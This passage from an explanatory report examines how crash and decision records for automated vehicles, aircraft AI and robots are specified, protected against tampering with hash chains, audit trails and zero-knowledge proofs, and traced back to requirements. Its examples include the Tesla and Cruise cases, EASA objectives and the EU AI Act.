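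The usual compromise is to keep a compact log all the time and raw data only around selected events. A car, for example, holds the latest images in temporary memory, overwrites the oldest, and saves what it holds when one of these events occurs. How well this works depends on which events are chosen as triggers.

The decision log in the last row uses the upper end of Temel's estimate of 2 to 5 kilobytes per cycle. Temel calculates that 100,000 robots would produce more than 30,000 TB in six months at the lower estimate. At the upper estimate, they would produce about 76,000 TB. Temel proposes keeping every decision in full for 24 hours, then keeping full records of flagged decisions and only summaries of the rest. Compression might reduce the lower total to between 2,000 and 5,000 TB, although Temel says that nobody has yet validated this at scale.

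The 24-hour limit would be risky for an incident like the one in Austin. If nothing flagged the car's decision to pass the bus, and the school district complained two days later, the operator would have only a summary. An operator using such a scheme therefore needs to give outsiders a way to report incidents quickly, and to keep full records for longer than it would if it relied only on the system's own warnings.

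### Aviation: three uses for the same data

Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper contains six objectives on monitoring and recording, numbered EXP-04 to EXP-09. EXP-04 calls for an indication of the level of confidence in the system's output. EXP-05 calls for the system to check whether its inputs are within its operating conditions, in both range and distribution. Each input can be within range even when the overall mix is unusual. For example, a landing system trained mainly on midday images might handle an occasional dusk landing but perform worse once most of its landings are at dusk.

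EXP-06 and EXP-07 require similar checks that the outputs and the confidence level stay within specified limits. EXP-08 requires the system to record the results of all these checks. EXP-09 covers the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards, including its interactions with the end user, and how to retrieve that data.

EASA distinguishes three uses of the recordings, each with its own demands.

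| Use | Who carries it out | What the data must make possible | Crash-protected memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring safety in operation | The organisation using the system, such as an airline | Find each deviation from expected behaviour, with its time, nature and severity; reconstruct the inputs and outputs during it and, as far as possible, before it; follow trends | Not required |
| Continuous safety assessment | The company that applied for approval, or someone acting for it | The same, so that the designers can check whether the system still performs as they assumed | Not required |
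| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators | Accurately reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs; identify when communication with the end user broke down; identify unexpected behaviour | Required if the system is on board an aircraft |

Suppose a camera-based landing aid places the runway slightly too far to the left for six seconds. The airline could use the recordings to find out how often this happens and whether its pilots notice. The designers could compare the recorded images with their training data and might find that the data included few wet runways. If an aircraft left the runway, investigators would need to know what the aid displayed, when it did so, and how the crew responded. They may need recordings of conversations or images of a workstation to find out, and EASA allows for both.

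Investigators may have to read data from a damaged memory chip, so EASA asks for ways to find the memory after an accident, technology that keeps data for a long time without power, and tools that turn the data into a form people can analyse. It prefers that the AI system send its data to a separate, dedicated recorder. The objectives set no sampling rate or retention period, so the applicant and the authority must agree on both.

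EXP-08 includes the confidence values and limit checks in the data for routine monitoring, which can be stored in ordinary memory. The requirements for accident investigation do not mention them by name, so an applicant who followed the text literally could lose them in a crash they might help to explain. EASA allows a single recorder to serve several uses, which would solve the problem, but does not require one.

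In these objectives, EASA also limits accident investigation to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents and do not establish individual responsibility. Judicial inquiries are excluded. The same data could still be useful in court, but a judge would need other records to find out who had approved a software update.

### What EASA has proposed since

In November 2025, EASA took its first step from this guidance towards regulation by opening a consultation on proposed specifications, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that they cover AI that assists people and AI that teams with them, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. The concept paper treats recording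 as part of AI assurance, so the recording objectives would most naturally become formal specifications within these assurance standards.

The public comment period closed in March 2026. AVweb reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, so the framework is not yet in force.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and accepted comments until August 12. It extends the guidance to Level 3, where the end user may be elsewhere or absent. It adds symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

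When no pilot is on board, investigators cannot ask the crew what they saw, so the log has to record more of what happened. If there is a remote supervisor, the log would also have to cover the connection, including any delay between the aircraft sending a message and the message appearing on the supervisor's screen. For symbolic AI, the log could record the rule that led to an action, which it cannot do for a neural network.

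### Cars: who was driving

UN rules describe two separate recorders for road vehicles. One is the event data recorder, covered by UN Regulation No. 160, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as speed, braking, steering and airbag deployment. It saves the data if the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, if an airbag or similar restraint fires, or if a device that protects pedestrians, such as a pop-up bonnet, activates. The memory can hold at least two events, and the regulation leaves out the date, time and location.

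These triggers suit collisions between vehicles better than collisions with pedestrians. Hitting a 30-kilogram child at 6 mph slows a two-tonne car by only about 0.1 mph. Even full emergency braking slows a car by only about 5 km/h in 150 milliseconds. A recorder that followed these rules would probably have saved no data from a crash like the one in Santa Monica, unless a pedestrian-protection device had activated.

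UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways while the driver attends to something else. It requires a data storage system for automated driving, which records when the automation was switched on or off, when it signalled the driver to take over, and when the driver overrode it. The storage system also records the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, serious failures and the triggering of the crash recorder.

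Each entry contains the type of event, the reason where applicable, the date, and the time to within one second. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version in use. When the memory is full, the system overwrites the oldest entries first. Under Regulation No. 157, national law determines how long data must remain available, although a note in the regulation mentions a proposal for 2,500 time-stamped entries to represent six months of use. At 100 bytes each, those entries would take up as much space as the raw images that the car in the storage example produces in a third of a millisecond.

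With so little data, the recorder can show little more than whether the automation was driving. Suppose a car hits a pedestrian, and the recorder shows that the automation was active at 14:03:10, that an emergency manoeuvre began at 14:03:41, and that the collision followed a second later. This establishes that the system was driving, which matters a great deal to a driver accused of causing the crash. It does not show when the pedestrian came into view, what the software took the pedestrian for, or whether it should have braked earlier. If the software had never detected the pedestrian, it would not have started an emergency manoeuvre, and the log would contain only the collision.

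The recorded reasons mostly concern the handover. An investigator can learn that the system asked the driver to take over because of a fault or an unplanned event, but not why the system chose its speed while it was in control. One second is also a long time on a motorway, where a car at 130 km/h covers 36 metres in that time.

The UN forum for vehicle regulations aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in June 2026. The forum's preparatory guidelines from 2024 call on manufacturers to provide a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a given use. They also call for monitoring and reporting once vehicles are on the road. An authority could learn much more from these measures about the manufacturer's reasoning and about patterns across a fleet, but it would still need a record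 of what the software detected in a particular crash.

### The EU AI Act: purposes without a list of data

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems classified as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) monitor its operation. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains how the Act's articles on logging fit together.

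For most systems, Article 12 does not prescribe a format or particular fields. It also does not require logs to be tamper-proof, although a log that someone could change unnoticed would be poor evidence. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop or sell the system, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers.

These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed them from the original date of August 2, 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting emergency calls, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

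The Act leaves the detailed requirements for aircraft and cars to the EU's existing aviation and vehicle laws, which it amends so that future rules take its standards for high-risk systems into account. EASA links its aviation proposal to Article 108 of the Act and to Chapter III, Section 2. That section contains Article 12, but the six-month minimums are in Section 3. The aviation rules will therefore need their own retention period if the EU wants one to apply.

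### The draft standards behind Article 12

The two draft standards are meant to fill in the detail. CEN's draft refers to the ISO/IEC document for general requirements and adds what the AI Act requires. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* describes CEN's draft as covering changes in the system's users and surroundings as well as changes inside the system. A log based on it might therefore record that an operator had moved a hospital model to a different ward, which could explain a sudden rise in errors.

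CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for an authority or the provider to verify that it conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. Because this is a test of conformity, a log could meet the definition without necessarily showing why an approved pedestrian detector, operating on a permitted street, missed a child.

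The draft requires logs to be kept longer than the Act's minimum in some cases. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That may take days after a crash, but a patient whose treatment was based on a wrong prediction might not discover the damage for years. A provider who deleted the logs after six months could have removed the only evidence of what the model recommended.

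Neither standard was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The ISO/IEC standard was at the final draft stage, and the European one was at the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment on it. CEN plans to publish the European standard on May 30, 2027, only about six months before the first of the new deadlines. Once the EU cites it in the Official Journal, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. Until then, each provider has to decide for itself which events to record for Article 12's purposes, and an auditor may disagree.

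### Robots and the ethical black box

Robots in homes and care facilities have had no equivalent of the flight recorder. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed one in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). Their recorder would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could establish the cause of an accident. A later draft standard for social robots, which interact closely with people, specifies a device or software module that records sensor data, motor commands and control decisions.

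The RoboTIPS project, led by Jirotka and Winfield, tried this approach in mock accidents. In one, volunteers acted out an accident involving an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the upper body. Other volunteers investigated by interviewing the injured person and the witnesses, then considering the testimony alongside the black box data. They had to establish what had happened, why, and what changes would prevent it from happening again.

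The interviews mattered because a recorder on the exoskeleton can show that a motor moved and when, but not what the wearer was trying to do or what training they had received. Investigators can also use the log to correct witnesses who are wrong about the order of events. A staged accident is useful for rehearsing the procedure, but it cannot show how often a recorder would lead investigators to the right cause, especially as real witnesses may be injured or worried about blame.

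### Which questions each record can answer

The table compares the schemes as written, so a particular manufacturer's recorder may store more. None of the schemes directly explains why a learned model produced a given output from a given input, but some preserve what an analyst would need to study that question.

| Scheme | Why was this person or system in control? | Why did the system take this action? | Why did nobody correct it? | Why did the model interpret the input this way? |
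|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash recorder (UN Regulation No. 160) | Little or nothing | No; it shows the car's movements and the use of the controls | Partly; it shows braking and steering | No |
| Automated driving recorder (UN Regulation No. 157) | Yes, including the reason for a takeover request | No | Partly; it shows takeover requests and overrides | No |
| EASA's EXP-04 to EXP-09 | Yes, if the record of interactions covers handovers | Partly; it shows the sequence of inputs and outputs | Yes, as far as the recorded interactions show it | Not directly; an analyst can use the stored inputs, outputs and confidence values |
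| AI Act, Article 12, with the draft standards | Depends on the events logged | Depends on the events logged | Depends on the events logged | No |
| Ethical black box | Partly | Partly; it shows sensor data and control decisions | Partly, together with witness interviews | Not directly; an analyst can use the stored sensor data |
| Temel's decision log | Not its purpose | Yes, for the choice between actions once the software has identified the objects | Not its purpose | No |

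## Keeping the record complete, unaltered and available

Even a complete record can be of no help to investigators, because the company under investigation usually holds the data. After a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California in 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that the car had stored its data in a format only Tesla could read. Federal investigators also needed the company's cooperation to see what the car had sent to Tesla's computers.

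A record can fail an investigator in four ways:

- The system never recorded the event.
- Someone changed or deleted the entry afterwards.
- The company has the record but does not hand it over, whether by choice or because it cannot find it.
- Outsiders receive the file and cannot read it.

Cryptography can expose a change, but it cannot make a company search its servers properly or explain its file format.

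### How a hash chain exposes a change

A log is tamper-evident if someone checking it can detect later changes. The usual method relies on a hash function, H, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 64 characters. The same data always give the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

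In a hash chain, the recorder calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

The first entry has no predecessor, so the designers choose a fixed starting value, h₀. The table applies this to the imaginary motorway crash from the section on recording, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash stored with the entry |
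|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:03:10, automation active | h₁ = H(entry₁, h₀) = 5c1e |
| 2 | 14:03:41, emergency manoeuvre begins | h₂ = H(entry₂, h₁) = 90ab |
| 3 | 14:03:42, collision | h₃ = H(entry₃, h₂) = e47d |

Suppose an employee changes the time in entry 2 to 14:03:38, so that the car seems to have reacted sooner. An auditor who recalculates h₂ gets 3f62 instead of 90ab and knows that something is wrong. If the employee also replaces 90ab with 3f62, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because the recorder calculated e47d from 90ab.

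The employee can still avoid detection by recalculating every hash from entry 2 onwards, which leaves no mismatch in the chain and takes a computer very little time even for a long log. Removing the end of the log is even easier. If the employee deletes entry 3, the first two entries still pass the check, and the record of the collision is gone.

Signatures make this harder. The recorder signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the secret key can't sign a new h₂, but a company that controls the key can sign a whole new chain. A reader also can't tell from the signature on entry 2 whether entry 3 ever existed.

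Outside anchoring deals with both problems. The recorder regularly sends its latest hash to a party the company does not control, such as a timestamping service or a regulator. If that party received e47d at 14:04, the company can no longer present a different version of the three entries, or only the first two. The hash reveals almost nothing about a long log, so the company can deposit it without disclosing secrets. Entries made since the last deposit can still be changed or removed undetected, so a car that deposits a hash every hour should also send one as soon as it detects a collision.

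All this proves that nobody has changed the anchored entries without leaving a trace, but not that the entries were true or complete when recorded. If the software mistook a child for a shadow, the chain preserves that mistake. The chain will also be intact if remote agents' replies are missing because the operator never set the system to log them.

In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) set three separate requirements for a log. It should be sound (what it records did happen), complete and tamper-proof. They imagine a cleaning robot left alone in a room where a vase is later found broken. The robot's log shows that its bumper touched something, which could have been a wall, the vase, or a cat that then knocked the vase over. Protecting this entry from tampering would not show which it was. They suggest combining a system's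 own log with outside observation, such as video, which may also capture events that the designers did not anticipate.

### An audit trail that includes human decisions

A hash chain can also protect the record of who approved a system. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes an audit trail of this kind for language models, though most of it would suit other learned models.

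In one of their scenarios, an AI assistant drafts notes for doctors after each visit. Months after its introduction, a hospital group's safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results, often where the doctor had used the assistant. Reviewers need to know which version was running, what instructions it had, and who agreed to extend it beyond the first small group of doctors. This information is often scattered across suppliers' documents, configuration files and emails.

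The proposed design has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to existing software write a log entry whenever a training run ends, a new version goes live or a setting changes. People use the same log to record approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations, such as a statement that testing is complete. Each of these human entries names the person responsible and gives the reasons, scope and supporting documents.

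The storage layer links the entries in a hash chain, with signatures and outside anchoring as options. A supplier that does not want to share its full log with a hospital can publish a signed pointer, which gives an entry's location and a few harmless details, such as the model version and a hash of the model file. An auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the hospital ran the file the supplier had tested. Alternatively, a neutral party could keep one ledger for all the organisations.

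The third layer lets auditors check the chain, pick out the entries for one model or hospital, and export them. Because every entry uses the same basic fields, auditors can also automate some checks. If the rules for high-risk systems required an approval before each release, a short program could list every release that lacked one.

Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version to show the design is feasible. They describe the extra work for developers as modest but report no measurements of speed or storage, and they have yet to study how auditors would use the system. They also say checking the chain confirms that nobody has cut the log short, which is true only if someone outside holds the last hash. They acknowledge that the trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. It would not show, for example, whether a manager read the test report before typing an approval.

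### Proving a property without revealing the model

Companies often resist audits because their models are valuable. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company convince an auditor that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the secret data behind it. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a system that applies such proofs to AI audits. The company proves that

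C(x, w) = y

where C is the calculation, x is the public input, y is the public output, and w is the secret part, such as the model's parameters. Beforehand, the company publishes a hash of the prepared model. Every proof is tied to that hash, so the company cannot quietly substitute another model when it makes the proof.

In their example, a bank shows that an approved model produced a credit score. A ventilator manufacturer could in principle do the same for a recommendation about a patient. The table gives their measurements for one of the proof programs they tested, run on a desktop computer.

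| Model | Parameters | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum | 110 | 0.61 seconds | 0.16 seconds | 33 kilobytes |
| Small neural network | 7,800 | 0.74 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 21 kilobytes |
| Image classifier in five sizes | 415,000 to 3.5 million | 7.7 to 7.9 seconds | Not reported | Not reported |

The simplest model normally takes 4.7 millionths of a second to run, so proving its result takes more than 100,000 times as long. The image classifier's nearly constant time is surprising because the largest version performs about 30 times as many multiplications as the smallest. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain that the program pads all five calculations to the same length. But they timed each version only once, so the result should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

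Even at 7.8 seconds an image, the imaginary car with eight cameras taking 30 images a second would need about 31 minutes of computing for each second of driving. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore recommend full proofs for audits of individual decisions on request. For a continuous stream, a company could prove a random sample of results. Proving one result in a hundred cut the average proving time for the simplest model to 5.7 milliseconds, but the decision that caused a crash would probably not be in the sample. Secure chips are much faster, taking roughly one to two times the normal running time in the studies the paper cites, but the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer.

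The main limitation is that the proof concerns the model whose hash the company published, which may not be the one running in its cars. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software behaved differently during tests, and say that a separate check on the running system is needed. The proof also applies to a rounded version of the model, with errors of up to about one part in a thousand, which could matter if a pedestrian's score fell just short of the threshold for braking. Finally, a valid proof shows only that the approved calculation took place, and the approved model could still be bad at recognising children.

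### Benavides v. Tesla: the missing snapshot

A company can't prove that data is complete or unaltered if it says it doesn't have the data. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. When he bent down to find a phone he had dropped, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

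The car's computer had compiled a "snapshot" of data from the crash and sent it to Tesla. Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* reports that Tesla's servers confirmed receiving the snapshot and that the car automatically marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally did. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center. He testified that a technician gave him some data on a thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted.

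The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla found front-camera video and diagnostic logs but said it could not find the snapshot under either identifier it used to search. Tesla concluded that the car had never sent one.

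In August 2024, the plaintiffs obtained the computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer, but a hacker working for the plaintiffs strongly objected because he thought this could destroy the evidence. The plaintiffs' forensic engineer, discussing the earlier visit to the service center, said that powering up the unit starts automatic processes, which can include software updates, and puts the snapshot at risk. The two sides eventually agreed on terms for the hacker to examine the data himself. Working from an exact copy of the computer's memory, he found within minutes data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Much like an outside anchor, that confirmation was evidence beyond Tesla's control that the record had existed.

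Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. A manager on its Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably acted to delete the copy in its central database. The plaintiffs alleged deliberate concealment, while Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent, but she ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

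A video made from the snapshot showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed McGee could have reacted if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer used the same video to argue that the car had failed to warn him the road was ending.

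In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Nobody outside the jury can tell how much the missing data influenced its decision. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the Post that the effect was probably significant, but Tesla argued in its request for a new trial that the dispute was irrelevant. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a page by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that wants the appeals court to overturn the verdict.

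### Cruise: an incomplete report to the regulator

The problem at Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was what it told regulators. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, according to Local News Matters (2024).

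Cruise had to report the crash to NHTSA, but its report left out the dragging. In September 2024, NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024). Two months later, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence the federal investigation and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would hold back a charge while Cruise cooperated with further investigations and sent them annual reports. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials gave Cruise credit for promptly investigating itself.

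The charge concerned Cruise's report, not the car's logs, so a hash chain would have made no difference. NHTSA would have been better protected if Cruise had been required to attach the video and the log up to the car's final stop. A report that ends at the first impact can seem complete to a reader who does not know the car moved again.

### Secrecy, privacy and who holds the copy

Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold a crash record. A few seconds of data show what a car detected and did, but a competitor could not rebuild the software from them. It is a much stronger reason to withhold the model's parameters and training data, and zero-knowledge proofs or a confidential inspection could help there.

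Privacy is harder to protect, because recordings show passers-by, passengers and patients who did not agree to appear in them. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing summaries or hashes instead of raw text where possible, and recording who looks at the log. They also warn employers against using such logs to watch their staff, a risk that remote agents would face. But hashing gives little protection to short pieces of data, because anyone with the hash of a licence plate can hash every possible plate until one matches. Blurring people would also make the images useless as evidence about a pedestrian detector. It is therefore better to limit who may see crash recordings than to remove details from them.

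The table compares four remedies for the problems in these cases.

| Remedy | Event never recorded | Record changed or deleted | Record withheld | Record unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain with outside anchoring | Little help | Exposes the change but cannot restore the original | Can show that a record existed | No help |
| Independent custody of a copy | No help | Preserves an original | Solves it for whatever the custodian holds | No help |
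| Mandatory format | Helps with the data the rule names | No help | No help | Helps |
| Decoding tool for investigators | No help | May recover deleted data | Helps if investigators have the device | Solves it if the tool is complete |

Independent custody preserved the snapshot in Key Largo, but only by luck. The car had already marked it for deletion, and the police kept the computers for five years without extracting it. To avoid relying on luck, a copy could go to an independent custodian straight after a crash. The raw images around one event came to 28.8 gigabytes in the earlier example, which is manageable for rare crashes, but the custodian would have to protect a large collection of private video.

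A mandatory format lets investigators use the same methods on different manufacturers' records. Kacianka and colleagues want logs to be standardised but extendable, so that engineers can add data later. In their example, recording the robot's position every five seconds might have shown what it hit. Standardising only a short list of events, as the UN rules for automated driving do, is risky because a manufacturer can comply without storing what the software detected.

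Decoding tools matter most when investigators have the device but not the manufacturer's help. A tool from the manufacturer could leave out data without anyone noticing, so investigators should test it on a recording whose contents they already know. Access may also be getting harder, as the hacker in the Tesla case told the Post that the company had since tightened its controls and he could no longer extract the same data. Such controls can keep thieves and forgers out of a car's memory, but they also keep out accident investigators, who would need a legal right to the keys as well as a description of the format.

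## Tracing a decision back to requirements, data and human choices

From a complete, unaltered log, an investigator can learn which software version was running during a crash and what it did. To find out why that version behaved as it did, the investigator has to examine how people wrote the requirements, collected the data and approved the release months or years earlier. Developers of conventional safety-critical software keep documents that link every part of a program to those earlier steps. When software learns its behaviour from data, one of those links is missing, and engineers and regulators are still working out how to replace it.

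### From a hazard to a line of code and back

The main guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA. It requires developers to keep two-way links between requirements, design, code and tests. A separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft identifies the hazards.

Thrust reversers, for example, direct an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and could make it crash if they opened in flight.

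| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The reversers open in flight |
| System requirement | The reversers shall open only when the aircraft is on the ground |
| Software requirement | The software shall permit opening only while both main landing gears carry weight |
| Detailed design | Set "permit" to true only if "left weight" and "right weight" are both true |
| Code | permit = left_weight && right_weight |
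| Test | Set the left input to true and the right to false; "permit" must be false |

A reviewer can read down the table to check that every requirement has code and a test, and read up it to find the reason for each line of code. If another line also permitted opening below ten feet, the reviewer would find no requirement for it, and an engineer would have to justify or delete it. DO-178C also requires developers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise, which helps expose lines that no requirement calls for.

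Certification also covers abnormal conditions such as invalid inputs and degraded sensor data, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. For the reversers, engineers would have to decide what happens when a weight sensor fails. The amount of work depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be. Level A software, whose failure could be catastrophic, needs the fullest tracing and testing. At level D, where the effects would be minor, developers do not have to trace requirements down to the code.

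A complete trace does not prove that a requirement was wise. In Warsaw in 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway with a tailwind, and one main landing gear touched down about nine seconds after the other. The software kept the thrust reversers closed until both gears carried weight, as its designers had intended. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. With a trace like the one above, an investigator can work back from the closed reversers to the rule and the people who chose it.

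### Where learning breaks the chain

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) is a presentation by a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies. It states that engineers can trace conventional source code to functional requirements, but cannot directly trace the detailed design that a machine produces in training back to what the system is supposed to do.

In a system that uses machine learning, engineers can still trace a requirement to detect pedestrians to the detector, and the detector's code to a mathematical specification, but they can't trace the requirement to the learned parameters. A reviewer who finds an unexplained line of code can ask an engineer to delete it, but looking for unexplained parameters is pointless because no single parameter has its own requirement.

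Measuring how much of the code the tests run doesn't help much. Processing one image runs nearly all the code of a typical neural network, so a single test could reach almost full coverage without showing whether the network recognises children.

Learning involves chance, as Delseny and colleagues note, so training twice on the same images can produce two slightly different detectors. McDermid and colleagues point out that developers also train, measure and retrain until the results satisfy them. An auditor therefore needs a history of the rejected versions as well as the final one, because the final version may still have a weakness that led developers to reject an earlier one.

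### Requirements for the data

A learned model gets its behaviour from data, so developers need requirements for that data. The University of York's AMLAS method, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published in 2021, sorts these requirements into four kinds. For a pedestrian detector, relevance could mean that the images come from the type of camera fitted to the car. Completeness would mean that they cover every light level the car will be driven in, and balance that they include enough wheelchair users as well as people on foot. Accuracy concerns the labels, such as whether the box around each person is in the right place. An auditor can check a dataset against these requirements, although how many wheelchair users are enough is a matter of judgement.

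The auditor also has to know that the dataset is the one the model was trained on. Developers keep adding images and correcting labels, so they need to freeze each version they train on and record its files, their origins and a hash of the whole version. Otherwise an auditor might find plenty of images taken at dusk without realising that the developers had added them after the crash.

EASA wants the data requirements to follow from the operating conditions. In the car industry, "operational design domain" means the conditions for the whole vehicle. EASA calls that the "operational domain" and uses "operational design domain" only for the learned component, whose conditions need finer detail. For example, the operational domain of an aircraft might include "dusk", while the operational design domain of its camera software would give a range of brightness and how often each level occurs. Under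 one of EASA's objectives, the applicant should trace the finer parameters to the broader ones where possible.

Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center write in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA gives developers little guidance on how to do this. They propose five steps. Developers describe how people will use the system, tabulate its operating conditions, and divide its functions until they know which ones need a learned component. They then specify the ranges and distributions for that component and use these to choose its inputs. Each step produces a document that the next step uses, so an auditor can trace an assumption about weather or traffic to the data.

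Werner and colleagues tried their framework on software that warns pilots of a possible collision. The warnings come from precalculated tables that are too large for certified aircraft computers to store easily, so a neural network compresses them. The resulting description was more detailed than earlier ones for the same use, which is helpful but does not show that the system is safer. The example is also unusually favourable because engineers can compare the network with the original tables and correct it where they differ. No such table of right answers exists for every street scene. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their framework meets only some of EASA's objectives.

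### EASA's W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down the left side and testing coming up the right. EASA's version for machine learning is a W, because developers have to verify the model once after training and again after installing it on the aircraft's computer. EASA calls this work learning assurance, and its purpose is to give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process.

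Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

1. Engineers set the requirements for the system and its learned component.
2. They collect, label and process separate datasets for training, for choosing between models, and for the final test.
3. Before training, they decide which kinds of model to try, how to measure them and how to pick one.
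4. They train and compare models until they find the best.
5. They test that model on data it has not seen, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check the converted model's accuracy, speed and use of memory.
8. Independent reviewers check that the data met the requirements and that the developers used them correctly.
9. Engineers verify the complete system against its requirements.

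Step 7 matters because conversion can change a model's results. Developers often round its parameters to make it run faster, and the rounded model may miss an aircraft that the original detected. An auditor who receives only the test report from step 5 has test results for the original model but not for the converted one used in flight.

The auditor should also ask how many models the developers tried on the final test data. If they tested 50 and kept the best, part of its score is luck. For this reason, Cima and colleagues warn that repeated use of the test data needs careful control.

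EASA developed the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that is developing software of this kind and has a commercial interest in a workable route to approval. They write in their report that others have successfully tried the process on aviation applications, but that the report has no bearing on future certification. EASA says it may refer to its guidance in individual projects through a Certification Review Item, a document that records how an applicant will address a particular certification issue. The guidance could therefore affect an approval before it becomes a general rule.

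### AMLAS and the safety case

An auditor who receives only test results has to work out why they should show that the system is safe. Under AMLAS, developers write that reasoning down as part of a safety case. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers produce evidence and a partial argument explaining what the evidence supports.

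For a pedestrian detector, the main claim might be that it meets its safety requirements on city streets by day and night. One supporting claim would be that the training data represent those streets, and the evidence for it would include the data requirements, a justification for them and the results of checking the dataset. An auditor can challenge any step, for instance by asking why images from Phoenix should represent Boston in winter. Under AMLAS, developers also keep a log of erroneous behaviour, so that the designers of the wider system can allow for mistakes the component is likely to make.

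In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2023), Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build a complete safety case for the learned part of a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The system ran only in a simulator, under deliberately narrow conditions. Their work shows that engineers can carry out the method from start to finish, but not that cars with such a safety case hit fewer people.

### The standards for cars and aircraft

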